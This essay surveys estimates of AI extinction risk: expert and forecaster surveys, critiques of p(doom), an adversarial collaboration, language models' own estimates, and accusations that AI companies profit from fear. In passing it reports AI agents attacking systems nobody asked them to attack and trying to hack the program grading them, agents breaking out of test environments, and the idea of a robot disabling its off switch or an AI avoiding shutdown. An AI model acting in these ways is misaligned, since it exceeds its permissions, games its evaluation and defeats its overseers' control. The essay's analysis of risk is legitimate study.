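The panel also estimated the risk of smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public said 35%. So the public isn't always more frightened than the experts, even though most Americans tell pollsters that they are concerned about human survival. Most forecasters who expected such an event had in mind cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. Some thought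 that smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a very large one could happen.

Even professional forecasters can misinterpret the wording of a survey question. In an earlier round, the institute asked experts what share of the panel would eventually say the world looked most like the rapid scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as though it were the probability of that scenario. It changed the report after a critic pointed out the difference.

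The people who work on preventing a catastrophe give much higher numbers. In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to publication of their answers, the median was 25% and the average 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

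The question behind the 25% figure didn't mention AI, so the answers also include risks such as nuclear war. The figure also covers disempowerment as well as extinction, and some attendees drew a sharp distinction between the two. One put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance that people would lose power for good, which might not make the future bad. Journalists could easily misreport the result as "AI safety leaders see a 25% chance that AI will kill us all". When the organisers asked where the field should spend more, 43 of the 59 chose the danger of people using AI to seize power. Respondents overall leaned slightly against spending more on the danger of AI taking over by itself, although those who expected AGI soon leaned the other way.

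The summit's guests were biased towards worry, since the organisers had invited people who already thought existential risk deserved their careers. Some readers also objected that the guests came disproportionately from one circle within AI safety. People who look into the arguments and find them convincing are probably more likely to work in AI safety than people who find them silly. But it would be a mistake to ignore everyone who works on a danger because they think it is real, since the group includes many of the people who have examined the question most closely.

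### Worry and wanting to slow down

Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten researchers in the London survey thought we should not develop AI as quickly as possible, while 29% favoured pushing ahead. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* described a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI (the most advanced systems).

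The two surveys asked different questions of different respondents, so the difference between 40% and over half can't establish that researchers changed their minds over that year and a half, though they may have. Rejecting development "as quickly as possible" is a milder position than wanting to slow down. "Slowing or stopping" also groups people who want a few more months of testing with people who want a permanent ban. And a researcher may want to slow down because of concerns about jobs, cyberattacks or the quality of research, without being afraid of extinction.

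The July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has a different weakness. It counts only people who agreed to sign, so we can't tell how many of their colleagues read it and refused, or never saw it. Its 1,171 signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They saw a real risk of AI accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, though the letter doesn't ask for a slowdown. The letter is very strong evidence that serious people inside the industry are worried, but it is a much worse measure of how many are worried than a survey with a 15% response rate.

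### Who is an expert on this?

The surveys define "expert" differently. Grace's experts have published in leading technical venues, the forecasting institute adds superforecasters, and the summit's guests worked professionally on existential risk. Their answers differ partly because these groups have different kinds of knowledge.

Judging the argument that AI is dangerous takes several kinds of expertise. Machine-learning researchers are the natural people to ask whether training is likely to give a system the wrong goals. But whether that system could then defeat humanity also depends on computer security, biology and military matters, and whether people would stop it in time depends on governments and companies. Similarly, an engineer who designs excellent car engines doesn't necessarily know how many people will die on the roads in 2050. It would be odd to leave machine-learning researchers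 out of a survey on AI danger, but just as odd to ask only them.

Technical knowledge doesn't guarantee the best forecasts of technical progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists estimated when AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median expert gave an even chance by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028, while the public said 2037. We will soon know who was closest. Superforecasters had badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics a few years earlier, and they may have predicted faster progress this time because they learned from that mistake.

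Nobody can check forecasts of extinction in this way, because extinction hasn't happened and nobody would be left to check them if it did. The closest substitute is a forecaster's record of predicting benchmarks or elections, which may not carry over to an event without precedent. It is therefore hard to say whether the summit's 25% or the researchers' 5% is the better estimate.

Researchers' opinions about safety research are easier to act on, since they don't require a forecast. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to prioritize AI safety more, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. The question defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so a researcher could support it without believing in superintelligence. Dietterich, who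 refused to fill in Grace's survey, wants somebody to pay for careful research on each risk and benefit. Grace likewise would rather people treated her respondents' guesses as a reason for more thorough analysis than acted on the exact numbers.

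## Can the chance of extinction be given as a number?

Many critics think the researchers' 5% and the safety leaders' 25% should not be called estimates. Hinton partly agrees. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Harford (2026) quotes him telling the BBC in 2026 that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

In his November essay, Pinker noted that Alexander had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three without giving any dates. He remarked that this made extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. The comparison is useful because people estimating the chance of extinction have no equivalent of the earlier nominations and current polls that people betting on Rubio can look at, or of the 2028 result that will show who was right.

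### What the number means

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, which expresses how confident somebody is, rather than a frequency, like the share of drivers who crash each year. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that takes AI dangers seriously, acknowledges that there is no standard way to calculate one. The theory of subjective probability requires only that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another. Audiences often take the figure for a measurement. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* complains of this in the case of an investment strategist who told CNBC that it was 50/50 whether AI would destroy humanity by mid-century.

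People also lose track of what the number covers. The journalist Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that Hubinger's figure of over 10% "sounds scientific", but she gave his deadline as 2030, although he had said "within the next decade". If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 4% over the four years to 2030. In November the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that there was maybe a 20% chance that within a year AI would have stopped people from living normally. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes him as including death, enslavement and the collateral damage of wars or biological weapons. These outcomes are far broader than extinction, so we can't compare his estimate directly with Hubinger's figure.

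### No cases to count and no model to trust

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the most thorough case against these numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They describe three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it, and think all three fail for extinction from AI.

One way to estimate the chance of extinction is to count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. For AI, people have tried several reference classes, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

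Another way to get a probability is to use a well-tested model. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can work out from the physics how often a huge one should occur. There is no comparable model for AI, because the unknowns are inventions and political decisions. In an earlier essay, Pinker doubted that such models work even for wars and cyberattacks, because the most extreme events are too few and too scattered to fit a curve reliably. He wrote that we can't replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, so a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 is essentially "a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence".

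The remaining option is to trust a forecaster who has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor object that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and that the usual scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different events, each would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the more accurate one to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

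Much of that difficulty comes from giving the two forecasters different events. If both forecast the same events, their scores would differ only where the true chance was below 1%, and roughly a thousand such events would be enough to tell the forecasters apart. So researchers could in principle identify a forecaster who habitually exaggerates small risks, but only with ordinary rare events that they can collect by the thousand, and Narayanan and Kapoor's first objection would still apply.

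Estimates vary enormously when there are no cases, model or relevant record to base them on. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave extinction from AI by 2100 a chance of 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. The format of the answer can matter even more. In a survey that the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% among people asked for a percentage and about 750,000 times smaller among people asked for odds of "1 in X".

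This is strong evidence that nobody should treat a p(doom) as precise, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low, because an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high.

### What would prove it wrong?

Andreessen raised the scientific objection in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), asking "What is the testable hypothesis?" and "What would falsify the hypothesis?" He complained that the main answer he got was that nobody can prove extinction won't happen.

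He is right that waiting is a poor test. Suppose one person gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. The first then gives survival a 90% chance and the second 99%. If humanity is still here in ten years, that is only very weak evidence for the second estimate, because survival was just 1.1 times as likely under it. Pinker told Alexander in September that he shared his appreciation of bets, and he thinks they should be about "verifiable predictions". A bet on extinction can never pay the person who predicted it.

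But people can test some of the steps in the argument even if they can't test the conclusion. Experiments can show whether AI can do AI research without help, hide its abilities from testers or copy itself to another computer. Someone who believes in the danger should be willing to say which results would make them less worried.

Forecasts of smaller disasters might also help. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, is part of a project in which AI systems forecast AI-caused harms of different sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth of humanity. Harford reports that these systems put the chance of the largest at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. We can check their forecasts of the smaller harms. If those prove accurate, we would have some reason to take the other forecasts seriously, but only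 if large and small disasters have similar causes. For example, if an AI's mistake made a hospital computer fail, we would learn little about whether an AI would try to take over.

Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer forecasts of things people can observe, though even these can mislead. When they were writing, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Under the forecast's terms, this meant doing well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% estimate but thought it meant very little.

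### Multiplying doubts

Pinker also objects to long arguments. In 2023 he said that people who fear extinction from AI add one dubious assumption to another until they are far beyond experience, a method that "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain". Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* reprints the passage.

The arithmetic looks good for him. If catastrophe requires five independent steps, and each has a 60% chance, the chance of all five is

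0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.08

So someone who thinks each step is more likely than not should still put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8%. People tend to miss this because each step sounds plausible by itself.

The usual reply is that the steps aren't independent. The rule for multiplying probabilities doesn't require them to be, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, but each number has to be the chance of that step *given* that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to control. If it is hard, each of the five steps has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 30% chance. Taken by itself, every step still has a 60% chance, but the chance of all five is now

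0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.30

Each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control, so the chance of the next one rises, from 60% to 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%. The chance of all five steps happening is therefore about 30%. Multiplying five chances of 60% ignores this evidence and gives only about 8%, so the combined chance is almost four times as high as that method suggests.

Dependence between the steps can also favour the critics. If the first four steps frightened governments into acting, the chance of the fifth might fall to 20%, and the total would be under 3%. The reply shows that 8% may be wrong, but whether it is too high or too low depends on how the steps influence one another, and that still has to be argued.

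Another reply is that there may be several chains. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, list five ways in which AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. Four involve an intention to kill, on the part of a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself, and in the fifth nobody intends it. Humanity has to avoid all five. They don't give probabilities, but if each route had an 8% chance and the routes were independent, the chance of at least one would be

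1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 0.34

A critic can answer that the routes share obstacles. People on remote islands and in submarines are very hard to kill, whoever is trying, and if one route fails for this reason, the others fail too. If the same obstacles decided whether each of the five routes succeeded, the total would stay at 8%. Listing more routes can also make a danger look bigger, just as listing more steps can make it look smaller.

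In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates does a more sophisticated version of the critics' arithmetic, using a range of possible values for each step because nobody knows the right number. His best estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and he finds that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. The product of the steps' probabilities is usually small because a single low value is enough to make it so.

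But a risk that is usually small can still have a large average. If there are two steps, and each is independently equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The risk is 9% or less in three of the four cases, but the average is 25%, and the average is what matters to someone deciding how much to spend on protection. Bates's calculation is a good reason to think we might well be safe, but it doesn't justify taking no precautions.

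None of this provides a probability for each step in the chain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability into four parts and calls estimating them "a daunting task".

### Is refusing to give a number still a bet?

People who defend p(doom) say that critics can't avoid estimating the risk by refusing to give a number. A homeowner who won't guess the chance of a fire must still decide whether to insure the house. If insurance costs £500 a year and the house is worth £250,000, a homeowner who goes without is betting that the chance of losing the house is below 0.2% a year, because only then does going without save money on average.

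Governments are in a similar position, because they either restrict AI or don't. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader, reasonably asked how they could be confident that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. He accepted their advice that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thought policies should also do some good if it is high.

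Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by arguing that the burden of proof is unequal. They think a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so whoever wants the restriction has to justify the number behind it. This argument is persuasive against banning a technology that millions of people use, but less so against requiring a few rich companies to let outsiders test their most powerful models, which restricts freedom much less.

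The insurance comparison has its own weaknesses. A decision shows only that someone acts as if the risk were above or below some level, not whether they think it is 5% or 2%. Insurance also pays out reliably, while nobody knows how much a given AI law would reduce the danger. A government needs to know how much its policy would change the risk, and p(doom) doesn't measure that.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has acted without settling on a number. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. He still agreed to advise a new AI safety institute that Tsimerman was setting up. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

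Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes it rational to believe, because the reward is infinite. If the stakes are high enough, almost any probability seems to justify almost any sacrifice. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would save about 8,000 lives on average, but nobody can tell whether a policy lowers the risk by that much or raises it by the same amount. The calculation is harmless if it only leads a mathematician to spend some time on the problem, but it would be a poor reason to shut down an industry.

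People can also admit their ignorance by giving more than one number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the example of a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. One in three is a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star, but the evidence allows for anything from one in six to four in six. Lohn calls the lower figure belief and the higher one plausibility, and the gap between them shows how much you don't know.

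A p(doom) of 25% doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. It could come from an expert who has studied everything and finds a quarter of the evidence on the side of catastrophe, or from one who has 0.1% for catastrophe, 0.3% against, and is ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. Both have three times as much evidence against catastrophe as for it, but the first finds catastrophe fairly implausible, while the second can hardly rule it out. Lohn's method would let a politician tell the two apart, though their judgements would be just as subjective.

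### Eight weeks of argument

If estimates of the chance of extinction came from evidence, people who shared their evidence for long enough should end up with closer estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project.

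The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and, every two weeks, held a video call with someone from the other side in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

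They were estimating the chance that by 2100 AI would cause either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was tiny. A permanent loss of power to machines counted only if it led to one of these outcomes.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

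Even the small movement wasn't all due to the discussions. Six of the concerned lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI more seriously after GPT-4 came out. One of these three went from 60% to 30%.

Both sides understood the opposing arguments and could summarise them well. They also largely agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Most of these sceptics were therefore not relying on the argument that AI's abilities would remain limited, although some thought AI would also need physical abilities that might take longer. The sceptics doubted that AI systems would often develop goals that could lead to extinction, that killing everyone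 would be easy even for a very advanced AI, and that people would fail to respond.

Over a longer period the two groups were much closer. For the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned 40%, to a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. This agreement is partly due to the wider range of outcomes, but timing also matters. The concerned expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. A sceptic with a p(doom) of 0.1% for this century may therefore be quite pessimistic about the following nine centuries.

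The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They and the organisers came up with about 250. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, because they wanted demonstrations rather than theory, and without one the concerned would become less worried. But on average the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each side, only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The effect of AI on the economy over the next few years, which people argue about constantly, mattered little to either side.

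This partly answers Andreessen, because both groups named observations that would change their views, though they expected to change them only a little. Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to general outlook. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans wiped out many large animals. Nobody can settle by experiment which comparison is better, which is again the reference class problem that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

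The sample was small, and the organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the medians don't represent anyone outside the sample. They also date from before AI agents broke out of test environments in 2026, the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for. The gap between the medians may matter less for policy than its size suggests. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

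Koçak and colleagues analyzed Lex Fridman's podcast, which required no cooperation from the people they studied, and also found that values play little part in the dispute. They used language models to sort each guest's premises into present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values, and to fill in premises the guest had left unstated. The models then compared optimistic arguments about extinction with pessimistic ones, over 9,000 pairs in all, to find where each pair diverged. Koçak and colleagues found incompatible conclusions in 82% of these pairs, compared with 37% for arguments about jobs. So the two sides do contradict each other about extinction, and aren't just using words differently.

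The method also shows which arguments Pinker's complaint about chains applies to. Yampolskiy's case that nobody can permanently control a superintelligence is a single nested argument, so one false premise could undermine all of it. LeCun's argument is more robust in form because it reaches its reassuring conclusion by three separate routes, and one could fail without affecting the others, though each still depends on true premises.

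### What does it mean if 241 language models agree?

In November 2026 a researcher at the University of Jena asked 241 language models from 33 developers the extinction question from Grace's survey. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Among the AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

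The models' agreement is good evidence only if their answers were reached separately. Developers train these models on much of the same text, including articles about p(doom) and the results of Grace's surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk therefore doubts that the answers are independent judgements and warns that they may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

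A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of *r*, then *n* models are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. The same discount applies to people who read the same blogs and work in the same offices, so a narrow range of estimates among AI safety researchers would also be weaker evidence than it looks.

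Some of Kauk's results are harder to explain as models repeating published estimates. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher answers, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. They may understand the danger better, or they may have absorbed more of what worried people have written. Giving a model more time to reason barely changed its estimate, so whatever produces the 10% is mostly there before the reasoning starts. Kauk suggests testing whether models give similar answers when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. If those answers were spread between 0% and 70%, as the researchers' were, the agreement would have come from the published numbers.

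## Does it matter who gains from the fear?

Nobody can check a p(doom) against the facts, so people often judge it by who gives it. Some of the loudest warnings come from people who run AI companies. Critics accuse them of using fear to advertise their products, win rules that shut out rivals, or avoid scrutiny of the harm they already do. Critics often make these accusations together, but each needs different evidence.

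### What the companies might gain

LeCun accuses AI executives of using fear as advertising. "Don't listen to CEOs," he told Axios in May 2026, because they have "a vested interest" in making their products look powerful. Customers who hear that a model might outwit humanity may well conclude that it can handle ordinary work, such as running a call centre. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on AI's dangers in January 2026, Quartz commented that it "also reads as a positioning statement".

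In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the bosses cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and did it so well that they came to believe it themselves. He therefore doesn't think they are lying. He quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who predict doom or paradise both exaggerate what AI can do.

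Ball's article also calls extinction a story that the AI industry imposed on everyone else. The companies have certainly spread the story, but they didn't invent it. Wiener was warning about machines beyond human control in 1960, and Ball himself mentions Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded.

The second accusation is regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gets regulators to serve it instead of the public. Suppose approval costs $20 million per model. To get one model approved, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. The big company might therefore welcome the rule despite the cost.

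David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and still advises the president, is the best-known person to make this accusation. In July, on the All-In podcast, he objected to people calling Chinese open models (which anyone can download and modify) tainted by intellectual property theft. He said this would wreck American open-source AI and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). In September he told CBS News that the alarm was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", as Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. That last claim is about what particular people did, so proving it would take something like messages between them,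 not just a motive.

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, accuses AI companies of avoiding scrutiny. She points out that the September warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She also links to a podcast about AI hype with Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, who has long argued that awe of future machines benefits the few companies that own the computing power. Lennard's timing argument is weak, because AI companies are nearly always facing some controversy. But her main claim, that talk of extinction is convenient for the companies "regardless" of what their bosses believe, doesn't depend on the timing.

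### One accusation, opposite policies

Critics who are suspicious of the companies disagree on what to do about them. Sacks wants the government to stay out of the way. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down, but should stop asking to suspend competition law "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process to replace product liability. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe has already chosen strict liability for software, under which a victim needn't prove that the maker was careless. Those rules apply from 9 December 2026.

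Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also fears that Anthropic and OpenAI will write the rules to suit themselves, but thinks Trump is a fool to say that no regulation is needed. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the fear itself is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands.

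So suspicion of the companies doesn't settle what the law should be. If they would shape the rules in their own favor, a government could have no rules or get someone else to write them. The choice depends on how dangerous AI is, which is the question the accusation was supposed to let people skip. Sacks prefers liability, which works well for a breached data portal because the victims can sue and the company can pay. But extinction would leave no one alive to sue, and even a smaller catastrophe could cost far more than the company owns.

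### Amodei's call to slow down

Much of the suspicion in September was about Amodei (2026), who wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program grading them. The incident did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

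His plan has three parts:

1. Companies give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first, regardless of what its rivals did. According to *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026), Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who head OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind, quickly expressed support.

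Sacks's word "cartel" has some force against the proposal that companies agree on limits. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei admits that some of this coordination would need government support. He also writes that pacing could give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Sacks presumably takes this as a company asking the government to protect its lead. But a leader also gives something up when it slows down, and a limit that applied only to the most advanced models would leave a start-up with weaker ones free to catch up. Whether the plan would shut out rivals depends on where the limit is set and who has to pay for the tests, regardless of Amodei's sincerity.

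Sacks also questioned METR's independence. That is a fair question to ask about any evaluator, because an evaluator that needs a company's permission to work has a reason not to annoy the company. A government could reduce this problem by choosing the evaluators itself and guaranteeing their access.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess risks, accept tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside them. The law would also pace the development of the most advanced AI in general, and set speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement. Amodei said that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and was taking first steps towards voluntarily following the other principles. He still thought that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. A cynic would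 say he holds this view because it keeps Anthropic in business, but you would also expect it from someone who believes, as Amodei says he does, that AI could cure most major diseases within ten years.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander thinks all three accusations are clearly false. In October 2026 he argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

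He relies partly on Grace's 2024 survey for the views of outside experts. Its respondents were mostly academics, so it shows that many people worry without a company paying them to, but its overall figure can't show that academics worry as much as company staff. Field's small survey is more useful here because it separated the two groups. Academics agreed slightly less than people in industry that the risks are overstated, which is the opposite of what you'd expect if the industry had invented the risks.

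Alexander also lists people who gave up money or jobs. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. These cases are good evidence of sincerity, but they don't show what the typical employee thinks, since people who leave an AI company without such worries seldom make the news.

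Some critics reply that outsiders may have backers too. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges that a network of charities, research groups and political committees planned a campaign for a government-mandated slowdown. The article appeared in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. If it is right, the public debate is less spontaneous than it looks. But people who believe in a cause usually organise and raise money for it, and the same description would fit campaigns against smoking or for lower taxes.

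The evidence that company leaders were worried early is strongest for Amodei. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology, he discussed the risk from superintelligence at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped to make them cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

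Amodei therefore didn't invent his fears to sell Claude, and even the idea of a coordinated slowdown is much older than his company. But money may have influenced his views since. Amodei now writes that pausing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because the models were too weak to learn much from studying them. Anthropic also had a far smaller business and less of a lead to protect in 2023, so a cynic could explain his position by commercial interest. Both explanations are reasonable and fit the timing.

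Alexander's remaining argument, that the plots would be stupid, works best against the accusation that the fear is advertising. Telling customers that software may kill them is a risky way to sell it, and even Lennard notes that AI stocks fell during the September scare. The argument is weaker against regulatory capture, which has worked in other industries. Companies also sometimes adopt stupid plans, so a plan's stupidity doesn't prove that no company is following it.

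Alexander's arguments all address the claim that there is a conspiracy. But Ball thinks the bosses believe what they say, and Lennard says it doesn't matter whether they do. Alexander could be right about every boss's motives without answering either objection.

### Can a sincere belief also be profitable?

Samrat X and Sharma think that AI bosses may be trying to fool us and that AI may also kill us, since the two "are not mutually exclusive". People can also profit from a warning and sincerely believe it, just as a dentist can profit from a filling and still believe the patient needs it.

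Amodei's own account of Anthropic shows how closely concern about safety and commercial interest can align. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top" because if a company acts responsibly and succeeds, its rivals will have to copy it to attract staff and customers. He concedes that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. So his concern about safety gives him a reason to want Anthropic to lead, which its shareholders want too. He says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Those cases would be the most informative, because in them safety and profit conflicted.

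Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to this way of thinking. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) criticises Alexander for defending a plan in which the more responsible companies build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin compares this with a technology entrepreneur's openly domineering plan. Alexander's is much more thoughtful in tone, but Buterin thinks both amount to saying that we are the good guys, so we should accelerate. Chief executives of AI companies who reason this way need not be dishonest. People who conclude that AI is too dangerous to build don't take that job, so those who do will tend to have fears that are compatible with building it.

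A stock-market listing increases the financial interest. Anthropic filed to go public about six weeks after Amodei's September essay, and Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #192* (2026) that the company's message to investors differed from its other rhetoric. Trading was due to begin on 19 November, according to his *AI #195* (2026). Comparing the two messages is a good test of the accusation that the warnings are advertising. A company that used the fear of extinction to sell its shares would want investors to hear about the danger, so a prospectus calmer than the chief executive's essays would count against the accusation. It would also give the public a reason to ask which version the company believed.

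### When a motive is evidence

A motive matters when we are relying on somebody's word. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and an independent tester warns you about it. She gives a warning for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. The chance that this one is dangerous rises to

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

Now suppose the warning comes from a company that benefits from sounding alarmed. It gives warnings for 90% of its dangerous models and 75% of its safe ones, so the chance is only

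0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.75) ≈ 12%

The company's profit motive makes its warning almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the warning false. If you thought there was a 10% chance that the model was dangerous, your estimate should stay at roughly 10% rather than fall to zero. The warning would be evidence of safety only if the company warned about safe models more often than about dangerous ones, which would be a strange policy.

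When others can check an argument or a test, the motive of the person offering it mostly doesn't matter. Russell's coffee robot has the same reason to disable its switch no matter who describes it. A drug company has an obvious interest in the result of its own trial, so regulators inspect the data and ask for more trials. Assuming that the drug doesn't work would be no more accurate than taking the company's word. Knowing the motive still helps in deciding what to check, since it suggests which results a company might leave out.

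### Was Claude Mythos a marketing trick?

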